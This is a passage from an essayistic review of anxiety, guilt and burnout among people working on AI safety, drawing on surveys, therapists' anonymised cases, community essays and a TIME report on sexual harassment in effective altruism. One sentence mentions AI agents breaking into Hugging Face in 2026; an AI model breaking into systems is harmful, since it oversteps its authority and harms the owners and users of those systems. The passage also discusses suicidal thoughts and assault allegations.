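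A forum essay on anxiety in AI safety applied the percentages to that field anyway. It also cited an estimate from an AI model, Fable 5, that AI safety loses 6–7% of its total output to mental health problems, with a likely range of about 3–13%. As a rough check, if the 52% who reported at least moderate harm accounted for the whole loss, each of them would be losing about an eighth of their output, or a little over half a day a week. That is believable for tired people, but it is an assumption, because nobody measured how much work people lose to "moderate" harm. A commenter added that believing the stakes are enormous makes people worry and also leads them to change careers and work long hours. Counting only the lost output leaves out the work that this belief adds.

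### From excitement to constant alarm

The therapists Rodriguez interviewed described a common sequence that often starts with a high. Rodriguez had felt this herself when she first came to believe in existential risks. She had learned something important that few people took seriously, it gave her a chance to do something that mattered, and the ideas were as enjoyable as good science fiction. She felt awkward about having enjoyed it. Greenberg thought the reaction was common, because people in many areas of life are drawn to special knowledge about the fate of the world, a sense of purpose, and a group that shares both.

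Some patients then enter a constant, low-level state of emergency. They remain aware that humanity is in danger and that nobody has the problem under control, so they keep looking for new threats and feel unable to slow down. After more time in the field, the stress can turn into burnout, often in cycles. One survey respondent described alternating between frantic, anxious work and deep burnout with procrastination. Burnout takes up time the person believed was precious, which gives them a new reason to panic and work frantically again. Some patients eventually conclude that nothing they do will make a difference.

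These reports come from only a couple of therapists, and their patients are people for whom the excitement wore off badly. Someone whose early thrill settled into an ordinary liking for the job has no reason to see a therapist about it. The sequence describes well how some people come to need help, but the therapists can't tell from their patients how many newcomers will go through it.

Fear normally prepares the body for a short burst of action. A cyclist who swerves to avoid a car is calm again within half an hour, because the car has gone. A person who fears what AI will do in the next few years never sees the danger pass, and each new model, shorter forecast or failed bill can renew the fear before it has subsided. Greenberg pointed out that living with this repeated fear is bad for the body as well as the mind, and can upset digestion.

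Some people stay alarmed because they think alarm is the correct response. Rodriguez admitted that she was still drawn to the view that constant fear is proportionate to the danger. Greenberg compared this with grief. Three or four days after a loved one dies, a person may eat breakfast without thinking about the death, then feel overwhelmed in the afternoon. Nobody takes the calm breakfast as proof that the loss was small. This is a good reply because how bad something is does not determine how constantly a person has to feel it.

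People may also stay alarmed because they believe alarm makes them work. A student who has always driven herself with fear and self-criticism, and has got good marks, feels it would be reckless to stop, but she has never found out how she would do without that pressure. Rodriguez noticed other motives alongside her guilt, including wanting her manager to think well of her and liking the idea that she was one of a few people who could make a difference. Greenberg said that people in a community that admires hard work can end up competing over who can wear themselves out the most, well past the point where anyone still admires it.

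Taking action seems to relieve some of this distress. Some respondents wrote that their anxiety went down once they started working on the problem, and that doing even something small was easier to bear than passive dread. This fits the therapists' reports if the distress has different causes at different times. Starting work relieves helplessness, but the work has no natural end, and another respondent wrote that the feeling of "I did enough today" almost never comes. The survey may overstate the relief, because people who felt better after starting are more likely to have stayed and answered it.

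Rodriguez had discussed similar topics with Hannah Boettcher in an earlier episode of 80k After Hours, the podcast's companion series, about therapy for people trying to have a big impact. Their topics included moral demandingness, burnout, perfectionism, imposter syndrome and the risk of over-intellectualising.

### How checking the news keeps fear alive

Many patients compulsively monitor news sites and social media. Rodriguez suggested that watching a danger approach can feel safer to people than being surprised by it, even though watching keeps them on alert. Greenberg recalled the first weeks of the COVID-19 pandemic, when people constantly checked any source of information and could talk about nothing else. People also scroll to rest from work, and then come across an alarming post about AI.

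Habits that clinicians call safety behaviours can keep an anxiety going for years, even though people generally become less afraid of things they face repeatedly. Someone who reads frightening news every day may therefore not get used to it. Greenberg gave the example of a friend who flies regularly but remains extremely afraid of flying. The friend constantly checks the weather, and he cancels or travels some other way if the forecast is anything less than perfect. Every safe landing teaches him that flying is safe if he has checked the weather obsessively and found it perfect, so he never learns that flying is safe without the checking.

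Checking AI news can work the same way. A researcher looks at her phone at midnight, finds nothing that needs a response, feels better for a few minutes and learns that looking brings relief. If she finds something alarming, she learns that she was right to look. Greenberg guessed that at least 97% of the time the reader is only reminded of a danger they already knew about, though he made that number up on the spot.

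Rodriguez raised the objection that flying is pretty safe and existential risks are not. A person with a phobia of flying can discover that the feared crash doesn't come, but quiet evenings can't prove that AI is harmless. The researcher who spends an evening without her phone can learn only that nothing got worse because she wasn't watching, and that she could still do her job the next morning. Some people do have to follow the news closely, such as a policy adviser on the day of a vote, but they can usually name the decision they need the information for.

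### Patterns in one therapist's practice

In 2023 the psychotherapist Igor Ivanov, who treats people working on AI safety, described six problems he often saw among them, illustrating each with a short anonymised case. One reader, who had nothing to do with AI safety, replied that he had all six. Ivanov agreed that the problems weren't unique to the field but said they were far more common among his AI safety clients than among his others.

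Cases like these can show that a problem exists and, unlike a tick-box survey, how one thought leads to the next. They are poor evidence of how common the problem is, because everyone in them looked for help. Suppose 1,000 people work in a field, 50 of them see the same therapist, and 40 of those 50 live in constant alarm. The therapist will see the problem in 80% of her clients from the field, but the share across the field could be as low as 4% if none of the other 950 people have it. Ivanov's comparison with his other clients is better evidence than a simple count, but people may choose him because they want to talk about AI. Therapists who disguise cases also choose which details to keep, and few real clients are as straightforward as Alex or Bella.

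Alex is an engineer at a start-up that is trying to stop ageing. He believes AI will either destroy humanity or bring about a utopia that cures ageing anyway, so he decides his job is meaningless and quits. He also wonders whether to bother investing, exercising or flossing, since his teeth won't matter if everyone dies and can be fixed if utopia comes. This argument leaves out every future in between. If Alex sees even a one-in-five chance of thirty fairly ordinary years, flossing is worth the two minutes it takes. Ivanov regards detailed predictions about life after advanced AI as wild speculation, and sees Alex's problem as a stronger version of the old worry that life has no meaning.

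A commenter used numbers to describe how learning about very large stakes could affect people's feelings. In the example, someone believes they can save at most about ten lives, and each life feels like one point. Then they learn about longtermism and calculate that they could save a million lives in expectation. People can't feel a million points of emotion. If the million lives feel like ten points instead, each life feels like a hundred-thousandth of a point. The commenter recommended rescaling in this way to care less and suffer less. But it could just as easily produce someone like Alex, to whom a useful job or a friend's birthday now means almost nothing.

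Dmitry, an undergraduate, is in a similar state because of overwork. He is always working on AI safety or thinking about it, has never worked so hard in his life, and doesn't notice that he has neglected everything else. When he burns out, he doesn't understand what has happened. He then becomes depressed because he can't work on AI safety, which was his only source of purpose, and he has no other interests to fall back on. Greenberg would explain this by saying that people value several things for their own sake, such as friendship and pleasure, and that their desire for the ones they neglect grows until they can no longer ignore it. One of Ivanov's readers wrote that the description of Dmitry matched what they were going through remarkably well.

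Bella was anxious before she became interested in AI. She now knows that nobody is sure how to make advanced AI safe, and she can't tell whether there is one year left or five, or whether events will move too fast for anyone to understand. People cope better with a threat if they can influence it or know when it will come, and Bella can do neither. The same helplessness affects people who can't join the field. A parent replied to Ivanov that they had learned how serious the danger was only after their second child was born, and couldn't stop feeling responsible for what their children might suffer.

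Bella's therapist makes things worse by treating her fear of AI as irrational. Cognitive behavioural therapists often ask anxious clients to consider the evidence for and against a frightening thought. This helps when the thought is that a friend who hasn't texted must have stopped liking them, but Greenberg thinks it backfires with people who have already spent years considering the evidence on AI and found it alarming. Bella leaves her sessions still afraid, and also believing that even a professional doesn't understand her.

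In December 2026 another clinician, Ramaiz, wrote in *Nominate a therapist to be trained to work with AI researchers* that people who work in AI probably spend their first few sessions explaining their job, which leaves a sense of disconnect. Ramaiz was starting a training course for other therapists and knew of no existing training for work with this group. Therapists are more likely to have heard of the subject than they were in 2023. Coleman (2026), in *AI anxiety has entered the therapy chat*, quotes Candice Thompson, a therapist in Silicon Valley, who says that no one is immune, "even my clients who are not working in tech." But a therapist used to clients who fear for their jobs may still be unprepared for a client who expects human extinction.

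### Comparisons with other people

Ivanov's other three cases depend more on how people see their friends, colleagues and critics. Chang works on interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI systems, at an AI company far from any hub. AI safety has become his identity. He constantly checks what prominent people in the field are posting, and he has a paperclip tattoo, a reference to a well-known thought experiment about an AI that turns everything into paperclips. When he talks about making AI safe at his aunt's birthday party, his relatives are a little curious but don't care much, and he concludes that they just don't get it.

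Most people get mild interest at best when they talk about their jobs at family parties. This hurts Chang because he has little else to talk about and because he thinks everyone in the room may be in danger. One commenter compared such conversations to being told about global warming, which he agreed was important but did little to fight. Another found people outside technology surprisingly receptive when he raised AI risk naturally and in down-to-earth terms.

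People can also become isolated without testing how others would react. The forum post *knowing too much alone* argues that people working seriously on AI risk may expect ridicule before they have tried to explain how the work affects them. They have seen critics dismiss *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress, as catastrophising. The post likens their condition to what some climate anxiety researchers call pre-traumatic stress, meaning distress about an expected disaster that hasn't happened yet. If the comparison holds, a holiday might not help, since the person still expects the disaster when they get back. But the comparison fits some of Greenberg's respondents better than others, because more than twice as many reported imposter syndrome as fear of death.

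Moving to a hub would give Chang more people to talk to, but it could also lead to different arguments. Rodriguez's therapists had patients who could no longer relate to some of their closest friends because they disagreed about whether superintelligent AI was two or twenty years away, or whether safety work at a company such as OpenAI was acceptable. Disagreements about an employer can be harsher than in most jobs because one friend may accuse the other of helping to end the world. Greenberg observed that people in such arguments often assume the other person has bad motives when that person is also trying to help but sees the facts differently.

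Ezra has just finished a degree in which he researched transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models. Everyone in the field seems so talented that he can hardly bring himself to apply. When he finally does, every organisation rejects him, and other applicants tell him they were rejected too. He has bills to pay, so he takes a job outside AI safety and feels sad about it. At first he underrates himself because he compares himself with the most successful people in the field. Later he takes the rejections as proof that his low opinion of himself was right, although a rejection is weak evidence of low ability when programmes accept only one applicant in twenty.

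Imposter syndrome is common in competitive work, including among young academics, but a commenter on Ivanov's post suggested that AI safety has a more particular cause. Nobody has a convincing solution to the central problem, so critics can find serious faults in almost any piece of work. The commenter, who was new to AI safety, had found it much less supportive than the technical fields they had worked in before, where people can feel they are contributing something valuable without doing anything ground-breaking. A safety researcher may work for three years and then hear from respected colleagues that the whole approach was useless or even harmful. Getting a job doesn't necessarily cure self-doubt in those conditions, and most of Greenberg's 60% presumably had jobs.

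Francesca, a computer scientist at a university, has different doubts. She finds the arguments for existential risk solid and worries about the risk. But she sees that some leading researchers agree with her, many aren't very concerned, and some consider the worriers weirdos. She feels confused, and the social pressure sometimes makes her wonder whether she is overreacting.

Taking expert disagreement seriously is reasonable, and Francesca would be worse at her job if she ignored it. It is painful because she can't settle the question by reading one more paper, yet she has to decide what to do with her career in the meantime. Rodriguez described the same problem among people already in the field, who may believe that their work has incredibly high stakes and also suspect that they are wrong about AI and wasting their careers. The belief makes them feel guilty about not working harder, and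 the suspicion makes them feel guilty about everything they gave up to do the work. A therapist who reassured Francesca that the danger was probably exaggerated would ease the first kind of guilt but worsen the second.

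## Personal accounts of guilt, fear and short timelines

People who believe the world may end soon have described the experience most fully in essays on LessWrong and the EA Forum. An essay can follow one person's reasoning from a forecast, through the feelings it caused, to a decision such as whether to save for retirement. Most of these writers had found something that helped them and wanted to help others cope, while people whom nothing has helped are less likely to publish advice.

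### Grief for the future

In *A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom* (2025), the writer expects AI to destroy everything they value within a decade or two, and puts the chance of a good outcome at perhaps 3% or 5%. They compare the feeling to loving someone with a terminal illness who has a small, uncertain number of years left, except that the writer has the illness too, and so does everyone they love or could ever love.

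Some of this grief comes from the writer's unusual hope of living for thousands of years. They grew up religious, believing in an immortal soul, and later came to expect that technology would let people live that long. A speech at their wedding in 2015 imagined dances that never need to end. They had never strongly felt that they would die at eighty or so, and they began to feel that they will probably die at all only in the last few years. Someone who always expected to die at eighty would lose a few decades in an AI catastrophe, but this writer feels the loss of millennia. Both would also lose the comfort of knowing that the people they love will carry on.

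Uncertainty can be harder to bear than a bad forecast. The same writer feels tempted to become certain of doom, because bad news hurts less once they have given up hope. They try to resist, since wanting the uncertainty to end isn't evidence about what AI will do.

### Children, savings and education

The writer became a parent in 2024 and doesn't know whether their daughter will reach adolescence. The baby's mother ended a letter to the baby by hoping to give her a good childhood and promising "a house filled with love". Duncan Sabien, a rationalist writer, thinks it frighteningly likely that he will die before his child turns twelve (Sabien, 2023, *A Way To Be Okay*). Other people hesitate to have children at all. Valentine, a co-founder of the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which ran workshops on clear thinking, says he keeps hearing the question of whether it is ethical to have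 them (Valentine, 2025, *Consider chilling out in 2028*).

Sabien makes an argument about Afghanistan that also applies to having children. After American troops left in 2021, the Taliban reversed almost all the progress women had made, and critics said twenty years of occupation had achieved nothing. Sabien replied that girls had gone to school and lived better lives in those years, whatever happened next. By the same reasoning, twelve happy years of life are worth having even if no more follow. Would-be parents still have to consider how such a life might end. But if they decide against having a child, they risk giving up a family because of a mistaken forecast, when the child might have lived to eighty.

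Valentine also hears people say there is no point in saving for retirement. Suppose a 30-year-old stops paying £3,600 a year into her pension for ten years. At a return of 4% above inflation, she will have about £115,000 less at 65. She may think there is an even chance that money won't matter by then, because everyone is dead or AI has made everyone rich. Her expected loss is then about £58,000, well above the £36,000 she can spend now. If a pound at 65 is worth as much to her as a pound today, she should keep saving unless she puts the chance of an ordinary retirement below about 31%. Someone who puts it at 5% would stop, but if they are wrong, they will find out when they are old and have little time to earn the money back.

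A degree is also worth most if ordinary careers continue. Students can often protect themselves against a wrong forecast with less sacrifice than savers can, by taking a year's leave for a fellowship instead of dropping out.

Short timelines can also make other good work seem less worthwhile. One LessWrong reader decided that the years of healthy life their donations bought were only about 40% as valuable as they had thought. They began to wonder whether to leave a well-paid job they could concentrate on and look for a way to prevent the catastrophe.

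### Guilt about rest

Some of the most detailed accounts of guilt come from 80,000 Hours' *Guilt, imposter syndrome & doing good* (2025), a compilation of interviews. Howie, the organisation's former chief executive, describes weekly meetings with his boss at an earlier job. He was too anxious to work for an hour before each one, which added up to more than a week's work each year. He would try to reason through difficult research papers while feeling as if a lion were chasing him. If he got nothing done in the first two minutes, he worried that he would waste the whole hour and became more anxious. His colleagues rated his work far more highly than he did.

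Howie has a long-term mental illness, so he might have felt much the same if he had worked at a bank. But effective altruism can give people a particularly harsh standard to judge themselves by. The therapist Tim LeBon describes moral perfectionists, who tie their identity to how good they are and may expect themselves to do the most good they can at every moment. Nobody can meet that standard, so they fail and feel ashamed. LeBon thinks that guilt can be useful, but that shame makes people hide and keeps them from getting help.

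Hannah Boettcher, another therapist, blames the habit of judging oneself like a project. Effective altruists learn to ask whether a project could do more good and to drop it if it adds nothing, which is useful, but they then ask the same questions about themselves. She advises them to separate how much good they do from their worth, so that they can admit they fell short of the most good possible without concluding that they are not good enough.

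Her advice deals with self-hatred but doesn't settle how much rest morality allows, so a person could follow it and still believe they ought to have worked on Sunday. Howie's hour before the meeting is a better argument against punishing oneself, because the punishment used up time he wanted to spend working.

### Mistaking illness for laziness

In *Mental health on the (AI) periphery* (makataomu, 30 November 2026), a writer trying to enter AI safety from a region with few contacts in the field describes years of depressive feelings, suicidal thoughts and low self-esteem. The writer recalls repeatedly mistaking signs of these problems for failures of discipline or productivity. A person who thinks the problem is laziness will try to work harder, and believing that time is short makes that seem urgent. Someone far from the field's hubs may also have no colleague who would recognise the mistake.

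makataomu then put off writing the post for about six months, partly because timelines seemed short and partly because it might not help anyone. The writer still expects little time but has decided that people can improve their lives fairly quickly.

Treatment can be worth the time even for someone who expects only three more years. Twenty weekly sessions take about twenty hours, and if they restore two lost working hours a week, the person recovers that time ten weeks after finishing. Treatment doesn't always work, but wanting to feel better is reason enough to try it. Suicidal thoughts call for prompt help whatever a person believes about AI.

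### Distance from people who don't share the belief

Ivanov's client Chang felt alone at his aunt's birthday party because his relatives were only mildly curious about his work. Valentine describes how people in the AI risk community can also create this distance themselves. He has heard them call outsiders "normies" or "NPCs", after the background characters in video games. He has also seen people speak respectfully while privately deciding that someone wasn't important enough to take seriously. If Chang thinks of his relatives this way, they will probably notice.

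Valentine recalls a retreat in about 2015 where he tried to explain to a facilitator how humanity was ignoring its real problems. The facilitator said that he didn't understand all of it but that Valentine seemed upset, and asked if he could give him a hug. Valentine started crying. The facilitator had no ideas about existential risk and may not have cared about it, but Valentine felt better and less alone. A relative who doubts the forecast could offer the same kind of comfort.

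### "Death With Dignity"

On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky published a post announcing a new "Death With Dignity" strategy for MIRI. He wrote that humanity wasn't going to solve the alignment problem or even try very hard, and that since survival was out of reach, people should try to help humanity die with slightly more dignity.

He defined dignity mathematically. If the chance of survival is *p*, the odds are *p* divided by (1 − *p*), and a project that doubles the odds earns one bit of dignity. The table shows how much one bit raises the chance of survival from different starting points.

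| Chance of survival before | After one more bit | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.1 |
| 10% | 18.2% | 8.2 |
| 50% | 66.7% | 16.7 |

Each row counts as the same achievement, so someone who thinks humanity is almost certainly doomed can still feel that the work matters. The change of measure is only emotional, because the odds rise whenever the chance of survival does, and a person choosing between two plans would pick the same one on either measure.

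The table also gives a reason to rest, because the same effort saves far more expected lives when the chance of survival is 50% than when it is close to zero. Yudkowsky wrote that he had worked hardest when the chance seemed to be around 50%, and had partly burned himself out. He wrote that now that the chance looked much worse, he was taking some time off and could be a little kind to himself. *A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom* draws a similar conclusion.

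The post frightened some readers. One said it had brought them to tears, and another felt they were going crazy when they saw how many people had upvoted it. In a popular reply, one commenter objected that aiming for dignity was emotionally the same as giving up. The April 1 date made things worse, because Yudkowsky ended the post by telling anyone who asked that it was an April Fool's joke. He later approved a clarification that only the title and that last answer were jokes.

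The post had the opposite effect on others. One reader wrote that it had helped convince them to try to solve alignment themselves, because they could no longer leave the problem to the experts. One of Yudkowsky's colleagues at MIRI would not have recommended the framing to everyone, and suggested that people try several attitudes and keep whichever works.

The post clearly hurt some people, but it is hard to say whether it spread despair through the community. According to the *Slow Guide*, many people became much more pessimistic after several events in April 2022, and nobody can separate the post's effect from that of the other events. The EA Survey didn't ask about the movement's effect on mental health until later that year, so there is no earlier figure for comparison.

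*Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* accepts the bleak odds for the sake of argument but calls the "dying with dignity" attitude demotivating and depressing. In card games, an out is a card that could still win a losing game, and a good player chooses moves that would work if it came up. Yudkowsky had warned against doing this carelessly, by adopting one comforting assumption after another. Someone who makes three assumptions that each have a 20% chance of being true is planning for a world with a 0.8% chance of existing. But a card player can play to an out without believing the card will come. A careful person could follow either post and do the same work, so the choice depends mostly on which wording keeps that person motivated.

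MIRI itself kept working. In *Transcript: Yudkowsky on Bankless follow-up Q&A*, an interviewer told Yudkowsky that someone at MIRI had said, "We've given up hope, but not the fight." By 2024, MIRI had become even more pessimistic about solving alignment in time and had made public communication and policy change its top priority (Harlan, 2024, *MIRI's April 2024 Newsletter*).

### Judging yourself by your effort

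Sabien's answer to the same dread is to choose a goal that can be met even if disaster comes. He often tells middle-school students not to put their "victory conditions" inside someone else's head. A child who can only feel settled once his parents admit they were unfair may wait forever, but he can decide that something else will count as winning. Adults facing extinction can do the same. Humanity's survival is mostly out of their hands, but if their goal is to do the best they can with what they have, they can succeed even if everyone dies.

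People can cope without believing something comforting. Sabien thinks it overwhelmingly likely that nothing he tries will work, and he still grieves, but he says he doesn't feel panicked or broken and can enjoy the present and make plans.

For a moral perfectionist, though, "I did the best I could" may be the cause of the trouble. Howie could always have done a little more before his meeting. Sabien defends the standard by arguing that people often imagine they had more to give when they were already at their limit, and that failing to do the impossible isn't a failure. This is true, but a guilty person can seldom tell where that limit was. A looser goal, such as doing a decent week's work and then stopping, would give them less reason to think they had fallen short.

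Sabien later wrote that he had probably been wrong about part of this. When he can't have one thing he values, he looks for another way to satisfy the deeper value behind it. A commenter persuaded him that people should also be capable of infinite resignation, the philosopher Søren Kierkegaard's term for giving up hope of having what you love most while continuing to love it. That correction matters most for the people with the most to lose, such as parents, who can't find a substitute for a child's future.

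*Another Way to Be Okay* (2023), which Gretta Duleba wrote in parallel with Sabien's essay, addresses people who fear climate change, pandemics or political upheaval as well as AI.

### Whether the alarm comes from the body

In a 2022 LessWrong post titled "Here's the exit", Valentine argued that some people keep thinking about doom to avoid painful feelings in their bodies, much as an addict uses a drug. By his test, someone whose body is in a state of emergency is responding to something other than the actual danger if nothing they do in the next few minutes will affect whether they survive. He saw basically no point in such a person working on AI risk until they had got rid of the pattern or could reliably stop it.

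Valentine was also describing himself. By 2012 he had been trying to save the world for about a decade. He left CFAR in 2018, and in 2020 he realised he had been using fear of the end of the world "like an addictive drug", so he tried to quit abruptly.

The observation about timing is sound, but his conclusion is too strong. Anxious people do useful work in every field. A frightened programmer, for example, can still fix a security flaw.

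Valentine's 2025 essay suggests a possible cause, which is that some very clever people may have suffered in infancy, before they had words for it, and may now express that pain as horror about the world. In his account, when these people meet, they confirm each other's horror, but nobody comforts them, so they have to express it more loudly. One reader found it implausible that childhood trauma had distorted the judgement of so many accomplished researchers on this question and not on others. Another offered a more ordinary explanation, that expecting the end of the world is a good excuse for not washing the dishes. Valentine admits that his theory would be hard to disprove.

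A forecast can also be right even if a person believes it for bad reasons. Valentine agrees that the concern is real, so his argument is mainly about how people should feel. It affects the forecast only if alarm makes people overestimate the danger. Researchers could test this by comparing how estimates change in people successfully treated for anxiety and in untreated people. Some members already doubt themselves in this way. One commenter wrote that part of them feared AI safety was a kind of group mental illness, while other parts thought the ideas simply made sense.

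### When feelings lag behind beliefs

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith worried about the reverse problem. He accepted the arguments for AI risk, but they didn't feel real to him. In *Predictable updating about AI risk* (Carlsmith, 2023), he argues that people should already be about as worried as they can expect to be once they see advanced AI up close.

Suppose Ana puts the risk of catastrophe at 10%. She thinks there is a 50% chance that next year's AI will impress her enough to raise her estimate to 40%, and a 50% chance that her estimate will fall to 5%. The average of those two estimates is 22.5% rather than 10%, so her beliefs are inconsistent. Either she should be more worried today or she expects to overreact next year.

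She may still know which way her estimate will probably move. If someone is 90% sure of something and will soon learn the answer, their estimate has a nine-in-ten chance of rising to 100% and a one-in-ten chance of falling to zero. The estimate will probably rise, but the average across both outcomes is still 90%.

Many people have felt this gap between belief and feeling. One person knew in early 2020 that COVID-19 was spreading and emailed their university about moving classes online, but didn't feel the danger until the university moved them. A long-time LessWrong reader found Yudkowsky's arguments convincing in 2022 but did little about them, and first felt the risk "in my bones" after AI agents broke into Hugging Face in 2026. Carlsmith would ask how much of the reader's new fear came from new information. *Alignment, Goals, and The Gut-Head Gap* suggests that people feel this gap because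 they have no concrete story connecting abstract arguments to events, so an ordinary news item can frighten them even if they had expected it.

Carlsmith now gives less weight to his gut, which was more sceptical than his reasoning. Sempere (2023), in *my highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk*, takes his unease more seriously. He thinks existential risk from AI is important but that something has gone wrong when people treat it as all but certain, and he is willing to act on that feeling even if his explanations for it are poor. He admits that he is partly reacting to a worldview from 2016–2019 that perhaps nobody still holds.

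Valentine's bodily alarm was too strong and Carlsmith's too weak, so the strength of a feeling is a poor guide to the size of a risk. Unease can still be a good reason to recheck an argument. Carlsmith's arithmetic applies to estimates, which people can correct without making themselves more afraid.

### Hopelessness and burnout

*Burnout, depression, and AI safety* argues that people in AI safety usually burn out because they have lost hope, and rarely because they work too much. They work on something they don't expect to succeed, and believe they will die if it fails. The writer knows many people who took weeks or months off and came back with the same problem.

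The essay suggests two ways to tell whether hopelessness is a cause of depression or a symptom. One is to check whether the person feels hopeless about most plans, including ones unrelated to AI. If so, the depression is probably causing the hopelessness. The other is to compare when each began. If the person was pessimistic about AI for years and felt fine, something else probably caused the depression.

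Yudkowsky doesn't fit this theory well, because he says he burned himself out when he had the most hope and eased off after losing it. Ivanov's overworked client Dmitry doesn't fit well either, because he became depressed after burning out. Valentine's explanation could cover more cases. He says people have a formula for burnout when a problem seems desperately urgent and their actions have no visible effect on it. They may work too much because the problem seems urgent, then lose hope because nothing changes. The report that time off rarely works is also weak evidence, because people who felt better after a month away had less reason to keep discussing the problem.

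The essay first advises readers to ask honestly whether their work is likely to help, and to stop if it isn't. It advises those who decide that a long shot is still worth taking to choose work they enjoy for its own sake. It also suggests that they imagine the work succeeding for one to three minutes a day, perhaps while brushing their teeth, and spend more time with hopeful people.

Some of this conflicts with the *Slow Guide*, whose writer refuses to feel better by adopting false beliefs or by looking away from the danger. Imagining success doesn't require either. Choosing friends for their hope is riskier, because people also pick up beliefs from their friends, but someone who lives and works only with pessimists runs the same risk.

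The weakest part of the essay's advice is the claim that exercise, meditation and medication are unlikely to help people whose problem is hopelessness. The essay itself says that hopelessness can be a symptom of depression, and someone in a bad state may not be able to tell which came first. A person like makataomu, who has had depressive feelings for years, could lose more by skipping treatment than by trying it unnecessarily.

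### Meaning and relief

The *Slow Guide* says its writer enjoys good meals, exhilarating drives, music and time with their daughter, though thoughts of doom sometimes spoil these a little. They have a tattoo on their left wrist to remind them to accept unpleasant feelings. When they stop fighting the fear, it is more likely to fade into the background. They draw on acceptance and commitment therapy, in which people practise allowing painful feelings while still doing what matters to them. For people who can think of nothing but doom, the guide recommends exposure and response prevention, a treatment for obsessive-compulsive disorder.

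Others find relief in settling a question for good. *uncertainty about my impact used to cause tons of anxiety* describes how its writer kept comparing a life of hard work with an imagined one of just having fun. They then realised that they couldn't be happy without at least trying to help, even with almost no hope of success. The easier life no longer tempted them, and they felt free. This works only for someone who is right about what makes them happy. Someone exhausted may need to keep the easier life as a real option.

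William MacAskill, one of the founders of effective altruism, told 80,000 Hours that he had become five to ten times happier after learning to work in a way he could sustain. Valentine remembers that when he joined the rationalists in 2011, people were excited about becoming wiser and building a wonderful future together. He thinks nothing has replaced that shared hope, and that people would be happier working towards a future they want than merely trying to avoid one they fear.

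### Forecasts that events have tested

Some of the older dates in these forecasts and fears have passed. In its early years, Yudkowsky's institute guessed that its own AI would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. When Ivanov described Bella in 2023, she didn't know whether there was one year left or five. Her fear that there was only one year left turned out to be wrong, while the five-year period runs until 2028.

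Yudkowsky also predicted in 2022 that nobody would listen to the people who understood the danger, which now looks too gloomy, at least about attention. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and warned of human extinction, the story spread so widely that a critic who considers the idea preposterous felt he had to respond (Hamiel, 2026, *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory*). Gilman (2026), in *The Epistemic Crisis Behind the AI Crazy*, treats the surge in such claims as a symptom of a society that no longer agrees on what justifies a belief about the future.

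As AI has advanced, some people have become more afraid of it and others less. The break-in at Hugging Face frightened one long-time sceptic. Another community member writes in *my ai vibes are shifting* that their felt sense of the risk had dropped from about 5% to 1% over a couple of years.

Valentine proposed that if the world in January 2028 feels basically as it did in mid-2025, the community should pause and reconsider its focus on doom. He was responding partly to *AI 2027*, which describes very rapid progress. A commenter replied that most people he knew with short timelines thought 2032–2037 was the most likely period, so an uneventful 2027 would hardly surprise them.

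Suppose someone thinks there is a 25% chance that Valentine is right and the alarm is mostly mistaken, in which case nothing terrible will happen by 2028. If the alarm is justified, they see an 80% chance that nothing terrible will happen by then. If 2028 arrives and nothing terrible has happened, their confidence in Valentine should rise only from 25% to about 29%. Another reader suggested that Valentine would persuade more people by encouraging them to calm down now, whatever their forecasts.

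The record of human extinction predictions is also one-sided, because nobody would be left to look back on one that came true. Predictions about what AI can do don't have this problem, so someone deciding whether to leave university could check a forecaster's record on those first.

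## Investigations and news reports of harm and burnout

Reporters and investigators looking into effective altruism and AI safety have mostly covered sexual harassment, abuse of authority and, since September 2026, stress among people who build or test advanced AI. They can look for documents, question witnesses and ask the accused for a reply. Essayists choose what to tell, and their readers seldom hear from the other people involved.

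### TIME's report on sexual harassment

In February 2023, TIME magazine published the accounts of seven women connected to effective altruism who said they had experienced misconduct ranging from harassment and coercion to sexual assault. The magazine interviewed more than 30 current and former effective altruists and people who live among them. It checked the women's accounts against documents and screenshots from the time, and with other people involved and friends the women had told soon afterwards. Many of the women spoke anonymously because a small number of people control the movement's best jobs. Much of the alleged abuse took place in the Bay Area, but the women also described incidents in three other states and abroad.

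Keerthana Gopalakrishnan read the movement's books as a student in India, then moved to San Francisco and volunteered at its conferences. She said that men at informal gatherings tried three times in one year to talk her into joining a polyamorous group, and shamed or pressured her when she declined. After a more troubling incident, she wrote on the EA Forum in November 2022 that the culture was hostile to women and that men controlled most of the access to funding. One commenter called her post "bigoted" against polyamorous people, another judged it "net-negative for solving the problem", and she took it down.

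Sonia Joseph described a dinner in New York in 2018, when she was 22, still at college and starting a career in AI research. She said that a prominent man in the field, nearly twice her age, argued that sexual relationships between very young women and older men were a good way to pass on knowledge. Her roommate confirmed that Joseph had told her about it, which makes it unlikely that Joseph invented the story later, though the roommate wasn't at the dinner. A second woman, who had dated the same man, accused him of trying to assault her while she slept. TIME didn't name him because one or more of the accusers feared retaliation, and the article includes no reply from him.

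The accused man's side is clearest in a case from a shared house in San Francisco. About a third of the residents were effective altruists, and the house hosted EA events but had no formal tie to the movement. In late 2021, an ex-girlfriend accused one of the house's two leaders of sexual misconduct. The other leader, a woman, supported the ex-girlfriend and said he had once climbed into her own bed without her consent. The police confirmed that both women had filed reports but gave no details. The man denied everything. He said the first accusation came months after a messy breakup, and that his co-leader was using it to take control of the house.

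The residents used a shared document to try to work out what to do. One of them noted that between 1% and 10% of people have committed sexual assault, depending on the definition, and concluded that there was a 27% to 96% chance of living with someone who had. The arithmetic is right for a house of about 31 people (1 − 0.99³¹ is 27% and 1 − 0.90³¹ is 96%), but it gives the chance that any house of that size includes at least one such person. The residents needed to judge one man whom two women had accused, and the calculation leaves out both accusations.

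They then brought in a mediator. Both women said the mediator doubted the accuser and dwelt on the man's career, and the co-leader recalled her saying they should never go to the police. The mediator told TIME that people had misrepresented her words, that she believed all the women, and that she often advises against involving the police because it can traumatise people again. She recommended that both leaders step down, but only the man did.

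The women blamed effective altruism itself, particularly its large male majority, its polyamorous subculture and the way its members work, live and sleep with each other. Julia Wise, who handled such complaints at the Centre for Effective Altruism, replied that sexual misconduct happens throughout society and that some of the accused had barely been involved in the movement. Seven accounts can't settle whether the movement was to blame, because nobody had gathered comparable figures from other groups, such as young technology workers in the same city. The accounts are stronger evidence of how women were treated after they complained. Another of the seven said her friends dropped her in similarly worded text messages, "as if there was a template".

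### The inquiries that followed

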